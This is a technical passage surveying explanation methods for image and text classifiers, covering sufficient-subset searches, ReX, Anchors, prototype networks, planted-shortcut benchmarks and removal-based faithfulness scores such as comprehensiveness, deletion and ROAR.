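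Reporting would make a choice harder to hide, but the bank could still choose. The checklist deliberately leaves the method open, and a bank could truthfully report the seed of its fourth run. A stricter rule could fix the method, K, the kernel width and the seed before the bank sees any explanations, which would rule out all the tricks in the example.

The choice of classifier also affects which features an explanation shows. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of cases, at least one of the top three features differed between the models, and in 8.0% the models had none in common. Sex could be among the top three for one model and not for the other, so a fairness audit might flag only one of them. The paper attributes these differences to the models themselves. If so, a bank could switch to a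 model because its explanations look more presentable, and those explanations would still be accurate for that model.

Bordt and colleagues would rather have the examiner test the classifier. An examiner must be able to send inputs to the classifier and see its answers even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the decision. With that access, the examiner can look for discrimination directly, so they consider the bank's explanation useless by then. An examiner might still use LIME to find words worth testing. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner, and not the bank, designs and runs them.

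## What a cropped image leaves out, and whether the crop alone gives the same decision

Even if every method and setting produced the same crop, it would only show where the evidence lies. Suppose LIME explains the label "goldfinch" with a crop of the bird's wing. The network may have responded to the yellow, the pattern of the feathers or the outline of the wing. Removing a region takes away its colour, texture and shape together, so the weight LIME gives the wing doesn't show which of them affected the decision.

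Changing one property of a region at a time can show which property affected the decision. Suppose the probability of "goldfinch" is 0.80 for the whole photograph, 0.30 with the wing removed and 0.35 with the wing turned grey. Most of the effect then comes from the colour. The usual displays don't include such a test, so viewers have to guess which property mattered, and people tend to go by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the object by its outline, while standard image networks mostly went by texture. A crop of a cat's head can therefore suggest that the network responded to the ears and whiskers when it responded to the fur.

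The location of the evidence may not reveal which class it supports. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, show a photograph of a living room that one network labelled "television" and another "home theater". The smallest sets of pixels that reproduced these two answers were similar in size and position.

Naming the parts in a crop helps a little. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) transfer part labels from a small number of annotated pictures to new ones, so that a crop becomes a phrase such as "head, wing and beak". Readers still can't tell from the phrase which feature of the beak mattered, and Rathore and Tadepalli note that the same explanation might hold for several classes.

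### Running the classifier on the crop

The direct way to test whether the crop contains enough evidence for the decision is to fill in everything outside it, run the classifier on the result and check whether the class stays the same.

A crop of high-weight regions can fail this test. The all-three classifier above rejects a crop of any two of its three regions. A crop of regions with large gradients can also fail. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a small change to a pixel may strongly affect the output even though other parts of the image contain the same information. The fill can also cause a failure, since the test blanks out more of the picture than LIME's copies usually do.

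Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, measured how much of a picture different rankings need. They started from a blank image and restored pixels, highest-ranked first, until the network gave the original class. These are the average shares of the picture for ImageNet photographs, including those for ReX, their own method:

| Ranking | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
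|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

LIME does well here. If a photograph has 50 superpixels of equal size, a crop of the top ten covers 20% of it, which would probably be enough to reproduce most of the ResNet-50's decisions. Many such crops would fail to reproduce the transformer's decisions. KernelSHAP's poor result may be due more to its settings than to Shapley values. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings. Krishna and colleagues, however, found that LIME and KernelSHAP ranked photographs almost identically when both used the same regions and plenty of copies.

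### Searching for a sufficient set

Instead of ranking parts and hoping that the top few suffice, one can search for a sufficient set directly. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call a minimal sufficient set of features a "sufficient input subset". For a set to count as sufficient, the probability of the class has to reach a chosen threshold. Their search, called backward selection, goes as follows:

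1. Try masking each feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss hurts the probability least.
2. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
3. Starting from the blank input, restore the features in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
4. Mask this subset in the original input. If the rest still reaches the threshold, search it for another subset.

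The invented forum post from the first section has the words "host", "posting" and "god". With a threshold of 0.70, the search starts by masking "god", because this raises the probability of Atheism from 0.80 to 0.91. It masks "posting" next, which leaves "host" with 0.77. The search then adds the words back in reverse order, starting with "host". This word alone meets the threshold, so it is the first sufficient subset. The remaining words, "posting" and "god", reach only 0.50 together, so the search stops.

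But "posting" alone would have scored 0.71. The search stops before finding it because "god" lowers the score of the remaining words below the threshold. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) includes this stopping rule as one of three conditions that define a collection of sufficient subsets, so a collection can meet the definition and still omit a word that would be enough by itself.

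Backward selection is also slow. It takes about 525,000 queries for an image of 32 × 32 pixels and about four billion for one of 299 × 299 pixels. For large images, a later version uses gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time.

Anchors, a 2018 method from the inventors of LIME, looks for if-then rules. A set of parts is an anchor if the classifier almost always gives the same class when those parts stay and the rest of the input varies at random. Typically, the class must stay the same in at least 95% of the altered copies. The method builds a rule one part at a time, drawing extra copies when two candidates are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that meet the requirement, it prioritizes those that apply to many other inputs.

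This condition is stricter than requiring the same decision with everything else blank. Suppose each copy of the forum post keeps or drops each of the other words with equal chance. With "host" present, all four combinations of the other two words give Atheism, so "host" is an anchor. With "posting" present, one of the four combinations is a tie at 0.50, so only 75% of the copies clearly give Atheism and "posting" is not an anchor.

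In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) search for sufficient sets in photographs. They divide each picture into 7 × 7 squares and call a set of squares sufficient if the network still gives at least 90% of the original probability when the other squares are blacked out or heavily blurred. There are about eight billion ways to choose ten squares out of 49, so they use a beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates. The widest search starts with the 15 squares that a heat map ranks highest. At each step, it extends every candidate by each of the 15 highest-ranked squares not yet in it, queries the network and keeps the best 15 results. A step therefore takes at most 225 queries.

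This method found a sufficient set of ten squares or fewer, at most a fifth of the picture, for about 80% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Filling in the squares in the order given by Grad-CAM did so for only about 50%.

ReX, from Chockler and colleagues, needs neither a heat map nor a segmentation algorithm:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Cover them in every combination and see which copies keep the original class.
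3. Give each rectangle a score, called its responsibility. By definition, this is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the rectangle, or 0 if there is no such set.
4. Cut the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat. If two rectangles are only sufficient together, one stays visible while the other is cut up. Stop when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four score the same.
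5. Do all of this from 20 different starting cuts and average the scores for each pixel.
6. Restore pixels to a blank image, highest scores first, until the original class returns.

Responsibility, as defined in step 3, is 1/3 for each region with the all-three classifier and 1 for each region with the any-one classifier, so it distinguishes the two, which LIME's weights could not do. Calculating it exactly would take far too long for real images, so the final set, though always sufficient, is only approximately minimal.

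Trędowicz and colleagues avoid combinations. Their method gives each pixel a visibility between 0 and 1, then adjusts all these values by gradient descent to keep the network's output close to the original while leaving as little as possible visible. The hidden areas contain a mixture of blur and a distorted version of the same picture. Unlike the other approaches, this method needs access to the network's gradients.

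The methods also disagree about when a set is sufficient:

| Method | Parts | What replaces the rest | When a set is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | Single words or pixels | A mask, for images the average colour | The class probability reaches a fixed threshold |
| Anchors | Words or superpixels | Random alternatives | Nearly all copies keep the class |
| Beam search | 49 squares | Black or blur | At least 90% of the original probability |
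| ReX | Rectangles, cut ever smaller | One fixed value | The class still comes first |

These differences can determine whether a crop passes. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with probability 0.60. Given only ReX's sufficient set, it gave the same label with a probability of just 0.04. That can still be the highest probability among a thousand classes, but few people would call it the same decision.

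The 90% rule excludes this case but has a different weakness, which Chockler, Kelly and Kroening criticise in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023). If a network gives the whole picture a probability of 0.30 for "dog", a crop with 0.27 for "dog" passes even if the network gives the crop 0.60 for "cat". The safest rule requires both the same top class and a similar probability.

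Reproducing the classifier's exact probability takes far more of the image than reproducing its class. For the washbasin, it took 82% of the image. Across three networks and three sets of images, the average was 53% with ReX's ranking and 54% with LIME's.

A sufficient set may also stop producing the same label when more of the picture is added back. The ladybug photograph from the first section has a very small sufficient set, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. So software that expands a sufficient set to whole superpixels to make it easier to look at has to test the expanded set again.

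### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Researchers who searched for the smallest sets of pixels sufficient for a classifier's decision found that many were unrecognisable. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each test picture, they kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection removed last, about 51 of 1,024, and masked the others. One network, a ResNet18, classified 94.8% of these masked pictures correctly, compared with about 95.2% of the full pictures. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the masked pictures than about the originals.

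Carter and colleagues then gave the ResNet18's remnants to other networks. They also asked four people to classify 100 pictures reduced in the same way:

| Who classified the 5% remnants | Correct |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 used to select the pixels | 94.8% |
| A ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| A VGG16 | 27.5% |
| Another ResNet18, trained separately | 25.8% |
| Four people, on average | 19.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% |

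The people did better when they saw more of the picture, averaging 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. People score roughly 94% on full images.

The comparison in the table is only rough, because the remnants shown to people came from three networks. But it shows that the remnants were nearly as unhelpful to other networks as to people, even to a network with the same design and training data. Carter and colleagues conclude that a network can pick up on many different patterns in these pictures.

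They also argue that the patterns are a real feature of the data and not a quirk of one network. New networks trained only on remnants classified 92% to 95% of the test remnants correctly, even when their design differed from that of the network used for the selection. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the selection kept whichever pixels best supported the original network's answer, so the positions of the pixels may reveal the class. The positions of randomly chosen pixels can't do this, and networks trained on a random 5% of each picture still reached about 50% accuracy. That is strong evidence that a few pixels contain real information about the class, but the selection could account for part of the rise from 50% to 95%.

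On ImageNet, the gradient version of the search found that Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of a picture to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Across 1,000 pictures, they clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. However, on CIFAR-10 the gradient version also favoured the edges, while the original search with random tie-breaking favoured the centre, so some of the clustering may come from the search rather than the network. Each set is still sufficient, because the network reached 90% confidence on those pixels alone.

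Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) had already found something similar with text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, they repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the network's answer stayed the same, a method they call input reduction. When they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", a network answering from a passage on Nikola Tesla gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions of about eleven words typically shrank to about two, and what remained usually made no sense to people.

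### Fifteen newer networks

The 2020 results come from networks that are now old. Kelly and colleagues applied ReX to 15 networks of five types, some with around a billion parameters, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average sufficient set covered 5% of the picture for the networks that needed the least, which were from the ConvNeXt and EVA families, and 25% for an Inception network.

The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two networks' sets with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sets' combined size. Between the best networks of each type, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. A difference in size alone lowers the coefficient. A set covering 5% of the picture that lies entirely within one covering 22% has a coefficient of only about 0.37. For EVA Giant and Inception V4, whose sets were of these sizes,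 it was 0.14, so most of the difference was in location. For a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the networks' sets shared any pixels.

Wrong answers had larger sufficient sets than right ones, by an average of 2.6% of the picture. Kelly and colleagues suggest using the size as a warning sign, but the difference is small compared with the variation between networks. On CIFAR-10, however, Carter and colleagues had found smaller sets for wrong answers. The two studies used different pictures and different rules. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while ReX only requires the same top class. Until somebody tests both rules on the same networks, the size of a crop is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

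Sizes from different searches aren't comparable either. Kelly and colleagues report that ReX's regions for Inception V3 average 24% of the picture, even though ReX accepts any level of confidence. The 9% in the 2020 study was enough for 90% confidence. That study only included pictures the network had classified confidently, which explains some of the gap. Its search could also pick scattered pixels, while ReX starts from whole rectangles. "Minimal" therefore means the smallest set of pixels that a particular search found.

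### One picture, several sufficient crops

A classifier can often reach the same decision from different parts of a picture, so a single crop can wrongly suggest that it needed the part shown. Chockler and colleagues found four separate regions of one photograph that were each enough for "starfish". In a picture of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre was enough for "bus", and so was the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one. Rathore and Tadepalli show three different crops of one bird, each enough for "bee eater".

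It is less clear how common this is. In a summary of their widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sufficient sets per picture, with two the most common number. But their breakdown of the same search lists 79% of pictures with just one such set and 18% with two to four, which implies an average of about 1.2. The figures can't both be right. Even if the lower average is right, a single crop would be misleading for nearly one picture in five. The kind of image matters too. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports that ReX, which can look for several explanations, found no images with more than one in the paper's medical datasets.

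A top-K display can also mix pieces of different sufficient sets. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if regions A and B are both present, or if C and D are, and 0 otherwise. With a wide kernel, LIME gives all four regions the same weight:

$$\frac{5}{8}-\frac{1}{4}=\frac{3}{8}$$

Which two the crop keeps is then a matter of chance. Only two of the six possible pairs, A with B and C with D, reproduce the decision when fed back to the classifier, so two thirds of the crops would fail even though all the weights are correct.

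Looking for a second sufficient crop can reveal a fault that the first does not show. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two sufficient crops included part of the racket, and the network gave each a probability of about 0.23. Chockler and colleagues found a third that showed only part of the player's shorts, and the network gave it a probability of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the crops with the racket would have found nothing wrong. Rerunning LIME is not a reliable way to find such cases. Chockler and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, finding another sufficient set exactly is no easier than finding the first.

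In medicine, a sufficient crop could leave out something a doctor needs to know. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* examines a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient regions contained one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, because one was enough for the network to detect bleeding. The necessary regions included at least part of every bleed, because removing only some of the bleeds would have left others for the network to detect. In the same paper, the mouth was sufficient but not necessary for a network that detects smiles. When a generative model redrew the mouth to fit the rest of the face, it consistently produced another smile, apparently guided by features such as the eyes and dimples.

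Showing several crops helps people predict what a network will do. Shitole and colleagues arrange crops that are each sufficient for the network's decision in a diagram, which also shows how far the probability falls when any one square is removed. They asked people which of two partly covered versions of a picture would get the higher score. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the diagrams raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while single heat maps didn't help.

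### Whether to blame the explanation or the classifier

A crop that makes no sense to a viewer may come from a poor explanation or a strange classifier. Running the classifier on the crop alone partly settles which. If it no longer gives the original class, the crop does not contain a set of pixels sufficient for the decision, at least with that fill. If it confidently gives the same class, it does respond to those pixels in that setting, however meaningless they look.

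Carter and colleagues stress this second case. They argue that if a network relies on nonsensical patterns, a faithful explanation should look nonsensical, and a method that favours sensible-looking crops will mislead its users. The crop of the player's shorts supports this argument, since it looked odd but was the useful one.

But passing the test doesn't show that the classifier relied on those pixels in the full picture. A network can respond to 51 isolated pixels on a blank background and still base its usual decisions on the whole animal. With a thousand pixels to choose from, a search can find combinations that happen to trigger one particular network. In that case, we would expect the remnants to fail on a separately trained ResNet18, as they did. It would help to check whether removing the pixels from the original picture changes the decision, and whether the crop still works on a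 background that isn't blank.

A classifier ought to be uncertain about a nearly empty input, so if it is confident, both the remaining pixels and the blank background can be at fault. Feng and colleagues treated this overconfidence as a defect of the network and trained their models to be less certain about reduced inputs. Input reduction then left more sensible words, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't fall. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks produced larger sufficient sets and higher accuracy. Randomly blanking 20% of the pixels, in both training and use, also enlarged the sets. This blanking lowered accuracy on normal pictures by up to 2.6 percentage points but raised it by about five or six on distorted ones.

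Small sufficient sets alone are weaker evidence of a defect, because a network that recognises a bus from one tyre may just be good at recognising partly hidden buses. Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and suggest they may have overfitted, meaning they learned accidental details of their training data. Yet EVA Giant, which needed only 5% of a picture, classified 89% of the test pictures correctly, while Inception V3 needed 24% and classified 80% correctly.

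### Networks that match crops to training pictures

One response to these problems is to build the crops into the classifier. Rudin, who criticised explanations of black-box models, is one of the researchers behind ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It justifies a decision by showing that part of the new picture resembles part of a training picture:

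1. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 cells, with a row of numbers for each cell.
2. The network stores a set of prototypes for each class, for instance ten for each species of bird. Training sets each prototype equal to a cell from a training picture of that class.
3. For a new picture, the network measures the distance d between each prototype and every cell. It converts the distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$ with a very small ε, and keeps the highest value for each prototype.
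4. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to a score for each class.

The display enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, cuts out the area with the highest values and puts it next to the matching crop from the training picture. The similarities, unlike LIME's surrogate, are part of the network's own calculation, but the network compares rows of numbers, and the software draws the rectangles for the crops afterwards.

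The viewer still has to guess why the two crops match. Both may show a bird's head, for example, even though the match depends mostly on its colour. To address this, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, altered the colour, contrast, texture or shape of a picture and measured how its similarity to each prototype changed.

A more serious problem is that the crop may not contain what produced the match. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, one cell of the grid corresponds to a square of 32 × 32. But the numbers in the cell are computed through many layers, each mixing in information from neighbouring areas, so they can depend on most of the picture. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this spatial misalignment and propose a benchmark that measures how much the match changes when only pixels outside the highlighted area change.

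*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the regions ProtoPNet matches can look very different to people. Pixel changes too slight for a viewer to notice made it match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's belly, and even ordinary JPEG compression could distort the matches. As with LIME's crops, one can test a match by blanking out everything except the crop and recalculating its similarity to the prototype. If the similarity drops sharply, the match may have depended on something outside the crop, although the blank background could also be the cause.

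## Testing whether the displayed features are the ones the classifier used

Even if a crop alone produces the same decision, the classifier may have used something else when it had the whole picture. Checking an explanation properly would require knowing what the classifier used, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Researchers have therefore built classifiers whose deciding features they already know, or tested whether an explanation has the consequences that a correct one should have.

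### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, a crop of the wolf's head is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while a crop of the snow is faithful but looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the explanation has legal consequences. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a faithful explanation doesn't have to be a good argument for the answer.

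People who judge explanations by eye tend to favour the ones that look plausible. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias, in which viewers who see a map highlight the object conclude that the network used it and that the map is correct, although the network may have used different features. Comparing the map with an outline drawn by a person, as Schallner and colleagues did with malaria parasites, makes the judgement more systematic but doesn't remove the problem. For text, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) similarly warns that words resembling the ones people marked as evidence may do badly on tests of whether the classifier's answer depends on them.

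### Classifiers that use only a few known words

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each classifier to at most ten words for any review. They then had LIME list ten words for each of 400 test reviews and counted how many of the words the classifier used were on the list. LIME found more than 90% of them on average, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

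Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also tested a method similar to Martens and Provost's, which removes one word after another until the decision changes. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's decision. LIME avoids this problem by removing many words at once.

The result is good evidence that LIME works on simple classifiers, but the test favoured LIME. A logistic regression on ten words is almost the same kind of model that LIME fits. LIME also used 15,000 altered copies of each review, three times the software's default, and settings tuned by cross-validation. The score counts only how many of the right words appear, so it doesn't measure whether LIME ranked them correctly or gave them the right signs.

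### Shortcuts planted in text

Networks are too complicated to read, but one can train a network so that it has to use a particular feature. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, do this for text as follows:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, for instance a single made-up word that determines the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut at random positions, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates. These copies make the training set 20% larger.
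3. Train one network on the enlarged set and another on the original set.
4. Check both on texts where only the shortcut predicts the label. The first network should get nearly all of them right and the second only half.
5. Explain the first network's decisions and check whether the shortcut words come out on top.

They used three shortcuts. In the simplest, one made-up word determines the label. In "token in context", that word counts only if another made-up word is also present. In "ordered pair", two made-up words determine the label by the order in which they occur. Real classifiers learn such combinations too. Some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating like "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing without the "out of 10".

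The score is the share of shortcut words among the top k words, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. These are the results for short film reviews and two kinds of network, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence).

| Method | Network | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 copies | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
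| LIME, 3,000 copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

LIME is the most consistent of the three, while each gradient method works well on one network and poorly on the other. But on Wikipedia comments, LIME's score for BERT fell as low as 0.59 for the word in context. A score near 0.5 means the method typically finds only one of the two words. A reader who sees the "3" without the "out of 10" would probably not guess the rule.

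LIME's results also depend on its settings. For the word in context, its score on BERT drops from 0.88 to 0.62 if it replaces removed words with a mask symbol instead of the symbol for unknown words. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT doesn't encounter the mask symbol in the last stage of its training. LIME found the single planted word in 98% of the Wikipedia comments with 1,000 copies, but in only 67% with 100 copies.

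The test is limited because each score comes from a single trained network and the planted words are artificial symbols that perfectly predict the label. Natural shortcuts are usually weaker and may involve several features that partly duplicate one another.

### Shortcuts planted in images

Planting a shortcut in images is harder because the network may use the pictured object instead. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and others gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and expected a correct explanation to highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the correct explanation was unknown.

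One solution is to make the original picture useless for predicting the label. Researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time by looking at the birds. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting the hue. If a network then scores above 95%, it must be using the alteration.

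They also counted every area that an alteration could affect as possible evidence, because a network can rely on something being absent. For example, if pictures of one class have a watermark at the top and pictures of the other class have one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top. An explanation that highlights the empty top edge is then correct.

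About 70 of the 100 networks passed 95% accuracy. For these, almost all the weight in an explanation should fall inside the affected area. None of the five methods, which included LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP (software for estimating Shapley values), consistently came close. SHAP did best, with 69% of the weight inside areas that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would have scored about 40%. One of the researchers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, was the lead author of the LIME paper, so the criticism comes partly from a developer of one of the methods tested.

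The measure is strict because many small weights scattered over the background can add up to 31% even if every region in a top-K display is in the right place. But the result does show that the weights of a whole map are a poor guide to how much the classifier used each area.

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compared pairs of networks in which a feature was known to matter more to one network than to the other. Some attribution methods gave a lot of weight to features that mattered little.

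### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for, which a developer checking a new classifier usually doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated such a developer, who had to choose between two random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy. One was at least five percentage points worse on test data, in which ten planted words no longer predicted the label. The simulated developer chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the word-by-word removal method. But Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that the developer would do the hard part, recognising every planted word as suspicious as soon as it appeared in an explanation.

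Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands. For some networks, they added a hospital's tag to all the training images of young children. Adding the tag to another image then nearly always changed the prediction to "pre-puberty". They compared explanations using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

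| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row covers a developer who suspects the tag and explains images that contain it. All four methods highlight it reasonably well. The bottom row is the false alarm: the maps highlight the tag almost as strongly for a normal network that doesn't use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it, at least with these gradient methods. (The study didn't include LIME.)

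The middle row covers a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the fault in this case. Their evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, since a similarity of 0.37 means the two networks' maps did differ. But a developer normally has no fault-free network to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight one.

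The methods did worse with background blur. They struggled to show that a network relied on it even when the researchers knew about the blur, presumably because blur isn't a distinct object that they could highlight.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For faulty classifiers, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, and warning people about possible shortcuts changed neither figure. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and who used a method that tests for a concept the user must already suspect and name in advance.

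*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But most of the well-known successes started from a suspicion. Telnoff and colleagues, for instance, already knew to look for identification codes on scanned documents. The forum posts with "Posting" and "Host" are a better example of discovery, but that shortcut consisted of words that anyone can recognise as irrelevant to religion. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

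### Scores based on removing features

Planted shortcuts show how a method performs on specially trained classifiers. For an ordinary classifier, the usual test is to remove the displayed features and see what happens to the output. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets with a common set of tests, made two such scores standard. Let f be the probability of the originally predicted class, x the input and R the displayed words:

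$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R\text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the words lowers the probability of the predicted class. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because the words alone give nearly the original probability. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures.

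In the invented forum post with "host", "posting" and "god", the probability of Atheism is 0.80. Displaying only "host" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03. Displaying only "posting" gives 0.23 and 0.09, so both scores correctly rank "host" above "posting".

Insertion and deletion scores test a whole ranking of d parts in a similar way. They are the area under the curve of the probability as parts come back or disappear, which is roughly an average over all the steps:

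$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}f(x\text{ without the top }k\text{ parts})$$

$$\text{insertion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}f(\text{top }k\text{ parts alone})$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Ranking the post's words as "host", "posting", "god" gives 0.50 for deletion and 0.73 for insertion. The reverse ranking gives 0.73 and 0.50.

These scores also depend on the classifier, so they only allow comparisons between explanations of the same classifier. For example, an image may have ten regions, of which three matter, and a ranking may correctly put those three first. The deletion score is then 1/11, or 0.09, for the all-three classifier, because its output drops to 0 as soon as one of the three is removed. For the any-one classifier, the score is 3/11, or 0.27, although the ranking is just as good.

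Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that removing features one at a time fails when features duplicate each other. If either of two features is enough to produce the decision, the test counts whichever one it removes first as useless. This is the "1 OR 1" problem again, in the test instead of the explanation.

A more common objection to removal tests is missingness bias. These tests give the classifier the same kind of unfamiliar inputs as LIME does, so the probability may drop because of the fill that replaces the removed words or regions, not because the evidence is missing. A test may even favour an explanation method that uses the same fill, because both then measure the classifier's reaction to that fill.

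*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that these scores may have little to do with a classifier's ordinary decisions. It modified classifiers so that their explanation scores rose sharply while their accuracy stayed the same. On a dataset of questions about medical trials, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency was 0.01 for LIME's explanations of the original classifier and 0.50 for randomly chosen words with the modified classifier. Both classifiers had an F1 score of 58.2. Someone who relied on the explanation scores would have preferred random words to LIME. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a more general point in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, noting that developers can build a model so that its explanations always look harmless.

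### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem of unfamiliar inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works like this:

1. Explain the network's decision for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour.
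3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure how far its accuracy falls below that of the original network.

The new network was trained on pictures with such gaps, so if its accuracy falls, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining pixels lacked. On this test, several popular gradient methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

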